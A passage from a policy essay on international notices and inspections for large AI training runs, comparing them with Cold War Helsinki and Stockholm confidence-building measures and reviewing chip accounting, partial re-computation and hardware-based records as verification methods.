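Take again the planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, from 1 March to late May. The company's government could satisfy the illustrative clause by sending this notice on 8 February:

> Developer: Meridian Training No. 4 Ltd. Purpose: a general-purpose model. Approximate size: over 10^26 FLOP. Start: 1 March. End: by 31 December.

A hypothetical notice from "Meridian Training No. 4" could be true and cover every required item while telling the recipient little. The named company is a subsidiary that a much better-known company set up to rent the chips. The stated size only repeats the notification threshold, which the recipient could infer from having received a notice at all. The developer could defend the end date as allowing for delays.

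The recipient would learn that somebody was about to start a large run, but not whose model it was or whether to expect it in spring or winter. The run could use anything from just over 10^26 FLOP to a hundred times that.

Two small changes would help most. The notice should name the company that will control the finished model and give the month in which the developer expects the run to end. A rival that knows the company can look for that company's data centres. If it concludes that the run will use about 100,000 chips, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day at the speed assumed earlier. If the run could end at any time up to 31 December, it could be as large as 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold. If it ends in May, the total must be between about 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

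That estimate fails if the rival cannot identify the cluster, so the notice should also state which size band the run falls in. Bands of 1 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP would be narrow enough to distinguish an ordinary frontier run from an extraordinary one and wide enough to allow for errors in counting compute.

The purpose can stay as vague as it is, because a government that wanted to hide a military use would not disclose it in a more detailed answer. A revised notice could therefore read:

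> The developer is Meridian Training No. 4 Ltd, which is controlled by Meridian Group. The training run is for a general-purpose model and will use approximately 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It starts on 1 March and ends in May. No items are withheld.

The last entry is meant to prevent a repeat of Zapad-81. The Soviet notice for that exercise left out the number of troops, and diplomats spent weeks asking for it. If states used a fixed form and had to write "withheld" beside any item they refused to supply, an omission would be obvious on the first day. Governments could still refuse to fill in the form, as the meagre returns under the Biological Weapons Convention show, but they would find it harder to pretend that a refusal was an oversight.

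Late notices need similar treatment, since the clause will probably have to make an exception for runs that developers decide on late. A government that uses the exception should have to give the date when the developer reserved the chips. Otherwise it could claim that a run was undecided until the day it began, the kind of claim that Ogarkov's plan allowed.

States could also agree to publish each notice after the run has ended. Outsiders such as SIPRI were able to compare notices in 1981 because governments had made them public. Delayed publication would give thieves and competitors little they could still use, and it would let outsiders see which governments habitually sent empty notices.

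### How AI companies have kept their own promises

Companies were making voluntary promises about AI well before governments began to discuss exchanging notices. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them accepted eight commitments from the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks these commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and grades each company on its public disclosures.

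OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

The scores measure how far outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their word. A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may have had excellent security and published nothing about it, since the commitment asked companies to invest in security, not to describe what they had done. Judged by these scores, many companies volunteered little beyond what the text demanded, as the Warsaw Pact did with its notices.

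Companies can also avoid keeping a promise by labelling a release as something the promise doesn't cover. Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, it told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. A short report followed about three weeks later. American officials had considered a similar argument in 1976, when they discussed calling the Reforger exercise a movement rather than a manoeuvre.

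This is only indirect evidence about states. The companies made their promises to the White House, not to one another, so a company that disclosed little did not risk losing information from its competitors. A state that sends empty notices can expect empty notices in return. States also have intelligence services that can detect one another's evasions, but their military secrets give them stronger reasons to say little. The White House commitments were broad, whereas the illustrative clause covers a few facts about a single event, which makes evasion easier to spot.

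The companies' record also matters more directly, because a government can put in a notice only what it knows. If a developer tells its own government that a run will be "over 10^26 FLOP" and end "by 31 December", even officials who want to be candid will have nothing more precise to send abroad. Domestic reporting rules would therefore have to require developers to state the controlling company, the size band and the month of completion, in the same form as the international notice.

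## From voluntary notice to inspection

Better forms would make a notice more informative, but the recipient would still have to trust the sender. In 1986 the Helsinki states gave one another the right to send inspectors to check. Supporters of voluntary notice for AI training hope that it would lead to inspections in the same way. How likely that is depends on what caused the change in 1986, and other notification schemes offer further evidence.

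### From Belgrade to Stockholm

The first review meeting, in Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, produced no new military measures. *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004) describes an acrimonious debate in which Western delegations wanted to examine how states had kept their promises, while Eastern ones preferred to discuss new proposals. The concluding document recorded little more than the lack of consensus and the date of the next meeting.

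In May 1978 French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing suggested more substantial measures covering Europe as far as the Urals. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepted the larger area in February 1981. By then the second review meeting had opened in Madrid. It lasted almost three years, through the Polish crisis and a dispute over nuclear missiles, and ended in September 1983 with a mandate for a conference in Stockholm. The mandate required new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe.

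The conference opened in January 1984, and NATO presented its proposals a week later. They included forecasts of exercises, 45 days' notice, guaranteed observers and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted declarations instead, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. According to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, this argument took up the first eighteen months. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and working groups began serious drafting at the end of that year. The Soviet Union did not indicate that it would accept inspection until late summer 1986.

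The Los Angeles Times reported that most of the hard bargaining took place in the last three weeks. The mandate required the delegates to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the document on 22 September.

NATO accepted a higher threshold than it wanted and gave up a yearly exchange of data on the location and organisation of forces. It also wanted inspectors to fly in aircraft from neutral countries, but the Soviet Union insisted on using the inspected state's own. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, told a congressional hearing that a leak to the *New York Times* in the final days had revealed how far Washington would give way, though he doubted that NATO could have won the point anyway (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986).

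| Provision | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments; 3,000 troops for a landing from the sea or a parachute assault |
| Activities | Manoeuvres, with notice of movements optional | Manoeuvres, large transfers and concentrations of forces |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days |
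| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Up to two from every state once an exercise reaches 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and parachute assaults |
| On-site inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip of 250 kilometres | Everything west of the Urals |

Unlike the 1975 rules, the calendar also restricted what states could do. States could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it a year before the calendar.

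A large exception allowed a state to give notice of an exercise as it began if it had not warned the troops themselves. The state needed to invite observers to such an exercise only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that Western governments had wanted this exception so that they could practise responding to a surprise attack.

### The first inspections

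Under the Stockholm Document, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. It had to give reasons, but the other state could not delay the visit by disputing them. The host had 24 hours to reply and had to let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They sent their report to all 35 states.

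Host states could bar inspectors from military installations and other sensitive points, but were supposed to keep these areas small. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Members of the same alliance could not inspect one another, because allies could have used up each other's quotas with friendly visits.

The United States carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet military exercise near Minsk (SIPRI 1988). The exercise reportedly involved about 16,000 troops, so Moscow had to announce it but did not have to invite observers. The Americans could see it only by using their new right to inspect. In September Britain inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise in East Germany.

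States had carried out nine inspections by late April 1988, according to Hansard (1988). The Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. The British government knew of no evidence that any state had broken the rules. In 1987, eight Warsaw Pact exercises were large enough to require observers, and Britain sent observers to all of them.

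These were good years for East–West relations, however. SIPRI calls the Stockholm rules "fair weather" measures, which armies can tolerate when they are not planning an attack. The inspections of 1987 and 1988 therefore show that the procedure worked between governments that wanted it to work, but they are weaker evidence of how it would work in a crisis.

### What made inspection possible

One explanation is that eleven years of notices accustomed governments to being watched. The Stockholm text gives this some support, because many of its provisions correct faults in the Helsinki rules. It required notice of large troop transfers, which ended the argument over whether Reforger was a movement. Hosts had to give observers briefings, a map and a chance to talk to soldiers, and let them use their own binoculars. Negotiators with no experience of poor notices and staged visits might not have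 thought of these details. The review meetings also gave governments somewhere to raise complaints, and one of those meetings produced the mandate.

But practice under the Helsinki rules did not improve steadily. Warsaw Pact states stopped inviting NATO observers after 1979, and the worst dispute over a notice came in 1981. Lachowski finds the record from 1975 to 1985 generally disappointing and thinks it did little to inspire confidence between the blocs. The Western example also had limited influence. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that since 1975 Western notices had routinely identified the divisions taking part, yet in 1986 the Soviet Union still refused to accept a rule requiring this.

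According to SIPRI, negotiators in Vienna first proposed and refined most of the measures later adopted in Stockholm. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been meeting in Vienna since 1973 to discuss troop reductions in Central Europe, and by June 1983 the Soviet Union had agreed there to some form of on-site inspection. Voluntary notice had not led to these talks.

Western pressure explains much of the final document's content. Barry said NATO's unity was the main reason for the result and an American veto had also helped. In May 1986 the United States had blocked a weak document on family visits and other personal contacts at a CSCE meeting in Bern, which made his threats to walk out of Stockholm more believable. Barry was praising his own side's work, but most of the practical measures in the final document did resemble NATO's proposals. Pressure explains the timing less well, since NATO had been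 united behind much the same proposals in 1984 without getting an agreement.

The change of Soviet leadership fits the timing much better. Lachowski credits Gorbachev's policy of openness with breaking the stalemate. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, also linked the agreement on inspection to Gorbachev's promise of openness when he spoke to reporters. According to SIPRI, Gorbachev had an economic motive as well, since he hoped that arms control would free resources for civilian industry.

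In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which opened Soviet territory to several hundred inspections over 13 years. No period of voluntary notice about those missiles preceded it. The Stockholm Document had set a precedent for inspection fifteen months earlier, but the increase from a few short visits to hundreds suggests that Soviet policy had changed more generally. That policy partly predated Gorbachev, since Brezhnev's concession on the Urals and the limited acceptance of inspection in Vienna both came before he took power in 1985.

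Voluntary notice helped governments write the rules for inspection but did little to make them willing to accept it. Without the Final Act, Gorbachev would probably still have accepted inspection in a missile treaty, but no conference of 35 states would already have been working on detailed rules for military exercises. If Soviet policy had not changed, the Stockholm conference would probably have ended in slightly better notices and a few declarations, even with the Final Act in place.

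It is even harder to credit notification with the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe and had its own inspections. Lachowski allows that the earlier measures may have been a catalyst but attributes the treaty to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

### Notices of missile launches and biological research

If voluntary notice tended to produce inspection, other notification schemes should also have moved towards inspection. The Hague Code of Conduct on missiles and space rockets is the closest to the illustrative clause. It began in November 2002 with 93 states and now has more than 140, although China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. Members give notice of launches and make yearly declarations about their missile and space programmes. They can choose whether to invite observers to launch sites and how much access to allow. France, for example,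 showed delegates its site in French Guiana in 2011.

After 24 years the code still has no verification. Russia suspended its notices for a time in 2008, complaining that other members, chiefly the United States, were not sending theirs. The code is not an entirely fair test of whether voluntary notice leads to inspection, because the major powers can detect missile launches with infrared satellites and so have less need for inspectors to confirm them.

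The United States and the Soviet Union had made a stricter, legally binding agreement in May 1988. Each must announce the launch of any long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead and give the launch and impact areas. These notices could not have led to the first inspections of Soviet missiles, because the two countries had already agreed to inspections in the INF Treaty, signed five months earlier. The 1988 agreement has since outlasted some inspections. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, it stopped taking part in inspections under that treaty but said that it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

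China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other of missile and rocket launches, and extended it for ten years in 2020. This shows that China will accept a duty to notify a partner it has chosen, even while it stays out of the Hague Code. The agreement has not led to inspections of launch sites either.

The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention began after a review conference in 1986, the same year as the Stockholm Document. During the 2010s, between about 65 and 85 states usually submitted one. By 2023 the number had risen to a little over 100, out of about 185 parties. From 1995, states negotiated a verification protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not detect cheating and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. The declarations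 continued, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

The declarations also failed to expose the worst violation. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia did not acknowledge in a declaration until 1992, after the Soviet collapse. In Stockholm, too, openness had followed a change of government.

A case on China's own borders is more encouraging. In 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to exchange military information and give notice of exercises near their common frontiers. A year later they agreed to limit their forces there and to check one another's compliance. The second agreement came so soon that notice can hardly have had time to build trust. China and the Soviet Union had been discussing both subjects since about 1990, after their leaders repaired relations. Still, the case shows that China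 has accepted military inspection by a neighbour it once feared.

### Eleven years and the AI forecasts

The Stockholm Document came just over eleven years after the Final Act. If states adopted the illustrative clause in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would agree on inspection in early 2038.

This would be far too late if the shortest current forecasts are right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts for AI that automates AI research, with median dates between 2028 and 2033.

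Others expect full automation later. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040, though he still put the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI before 2029 at about 20 per cent. If his median is right, a process as slow as the Helsinki one would finish about two years before full automation.

Agreeing on inspections need not take eleven years, though. The Stockholm conference took 33 months, and the first inspection followed eleven months after the agreement. At that speed, AI talks that opened in January 2027 would finish around the end of September 2029, with a first inspection in August 2030. That would be before Erdil's median and some of the 2025 forecasts, but after the AI Futures Project's. States that take the shortest forecasts seriously would need to agree within months on some form of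 checking, as the Stockholm delegates did once Moscow had changed its position.

### How to check a training run

Four inspectors with binoculars could judge whether a field contained 13,000 soldiers. Checking a declaration about AI training takes more equipment, and some of the methods are further developed than others.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | What notices could prepare |
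|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and data centres | How much computing power a state has left undeclared | Feasible for new chips and large sites, harder for chips already sold or smuggled | A first declaration of large clusters and their chips |
| Partial re-computation | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Worked out in principle and tried on small models | A common way to count compute and keep records |
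| Hardware-based records | What particular chips were doing | Partly available, but unproven against a state that controls the chips | A standard format for the records |
| Inspectors | Whether sites and equipment match the declarations | Basic methods exist, but the right of entry does not | Contact points, site lists and procedures |

Chip accounting is a subtraction:

undeclared chips = chips made or bought − chips exported, sold or scrapped − chips declared.

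A ten per cent error in a count of a million chips could leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory. For existing chips, they would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. They argue that new production will not soon make the existing chips unimportant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

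Inspectors can use partial re-computation to test a training run that the developer has declared. Yonadav Shavit describes a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model, together with the code and data for the next stretch of training. Inspectors later pick some stretches at random, repeat the computation and check whether they arrive at the next saved state.

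Take the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 87 days, and divide it into 1,000 stretches of about two hours. Repeating 20 of them would take just under two days on the original cluster, or 17 days on a tenth of it. If a share *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors check *n*, then approximately

chance of finding at least one false stretch = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the developer used a tenth of the stretches to train a different model and invented the records for them, checking 20 stretches would have about an 88 per cent chance of exposing the false records. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 18 per cent, so inspectors would need a much larger sample.

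Repeating the same training can give slightly different results, because computers may add numbers in a different order, and inspectors have to distinguish these differences from cheating. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat when a model has interacted with live software. Inspectors also need access to the code and data, which developers guard closely. The two sides could do the work on a sealed cluster that both had examined, but they would first have to agree on how to build one. Re-computation on one cluster would also not reveal a secret run on another.

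Hardware-based records would reduce the need to trust the developer's files. A chip, or a device attached to it, could periodically record a fingerprint of the model and sign it with a key that the owner cannot copy. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Some chips already have security features that could help, but a state that owns the chips has years to attack them in its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues describe remote checking methods as early-stage and want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first.

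Baker, Kulp and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They identify six largely independent approaches, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Three rely on chips or attached devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers add that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

A system of voluntary notices could help governments prepare for inspections with little extra effort. Governments would have to name offices to send and answer the notices, and agree on how to count compute. A first declaration could list each country's large clusters, which would give later inspectors a figure to check.

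The message at the end of a run could also include a fingerprint of the saved training records. This would reveal nothing about the model, but if states agreed on inspection two years later, the developer could not rewrite its records to suit the inspectors' questions. But the fingerprint would not prove that the records were accurate in the first place. Developers would also have to keep the records, which for a large model could take up several petabytes.

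Voluntary notices cannot locate hidden chips, make hardware tamper-proof or get inspectors into a closed facility. Governments would have to fund the technical work separately, and they could begin now without any agreement.

### Three ways to begin

States could start with voluntary notice, begin on terms like those of Stockholm, or go straight to a binding agreement.

Voluntary notice is the easiest form of transparency to obtain. Two governments could arrange it by exchanging letters, and no foreign official would enter a company's building. It would give both sides practice and leave offices, forms and baseline figures for whoever negotiated the next step. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, suggest building up to their agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, because the political will for the full agreement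 does not exist and arms control has often developed this way.

Weak notice could also become a substitute for verification. A government under pressure to control AI could cite its notices as evidence of action, and companies could argue that a system was already in place. The Hague Code and the biological declarations have both lasted for decades without inspection, but this does not prove that they prevented it. The United States objected to the biological protocol over secrecy and the protocol's ability to catch cheats, and it would probably have done so even if nobody had ever sent a declaration. These cases suggest only that notice by itself creates little pressure for anything stronger.

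A Stockholm-type agreement for AI could combine a yearly calendar of planned large runs with compulsory notices, guaranteed observers and up to three short-notice inspections a year in each country. If a Chinese team asked on a Monday morning to inspect a data centre in Texas, the US government would have to reply by Tuesday morning and admit the team by that evening. The team would then have two days at the site to count chips, read electricity meters and compare the developer's records with earlier notices.

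An agreement modelled on the Stockholm Document would be politically rather than legally binding, so it would not need Senate ratification, though governments might need new laws to let inspectors into private buildings. It also would not have to wait for new chips. Refusing an inspection would be an obvious breach within a day, whereas a state can spend weeks answering questions about a vague notice. Three inspections a year would reach only a small share of a large country's data centres, but governments could use satellites and intelligence to choose the most suspicious ones.

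The military rules would need two changes, however, and companies would resist both. First, inspectors would need the right to see stored records, because an operator can stop a training run in seconds, whereas a division cannot leave a training ground unnoticed in 36 hours. The agreement would have to say how long developers must keep those records. Second, the exemption for sensitive points would need to be much narrower, since a host could otherwise call the whole computer hall sensitive.

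The larger obstacle is political. NATO proposed terms like these in 1984, and the Soviet Union refused inspection for more than two years. China and the United States have so far agreed only on a channel for AI incidents. A demand for immediate inspection might end the talks, or it might reveal that one side is more willing than the other expected. The Soviet Union had demanded a permanent consultative body alongside inspection, but in Stockholm it accepted inspection without one, as Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. Western governments had misjudged what Moscow would require.

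The case for going directly to a binding agreement is strongest if the danger is both near and extreme. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a governing council that includes both countries. It would ban the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones, bring AI chips into supervised facilities and restrict some research. The INF Treaty is a useful precedent because rivals moved to very intrusive inspection without a voluntary stage.

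Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary measures can produce enough trust. If states could choose which chips to submit for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Waiting also makes inspection harder. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If inspectors had to watch clusters as small as 900 chips today, they would have to watch clusters as small as 100 in two years. By then, more chips would have spread, and governments might have built secret facilities.

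They acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and impose costs on industry. It also depends on leaders becoming convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, and neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted that view as policy. A government that thinks the risk is small would see little reason to accept these drawbacks, however good the verification was.

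The choice depends partly on forecasts of full automation. If the shortest forecasts are right, a voluntary stage of several years would use up the time in which inspection could still matter, and hardware-based records might not be ready either. Crude inspections based on chip counts and stored records would then be better than waiting for good ones. If full automation is more than a decade away, states have time to begin with notice and develop the technology, though they might also grow comfortable with notice alone.

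Governments that are willing to accept inspection should therefore start with Stockholm-type terms. Where they are not, voluntary notice is still worth trying, provided that the first agreement sets a date for negotiating the next. The Final Act scheduled only a general review, and Belgrade achieved nothing. The Madrid mandate worked better because it required verifiable measures and gave the negotiators a deadline. An AI version could read:

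> The participating States will open negotiations within twelve months on verifiable measures covering all their large AI training runs, and will aim to conclude them within a further twelve months.

It would be better to keep the duty to give notice even if the talks fail, and to require each government to state publicly, at the end of the second year, which forms of inspection it had refused. A clause ending the duty if the talks failed would stop notice from becoming a permanent substitute for inspection, but it would also let a state that disliked giving notice escape the duty by blocking the talks.
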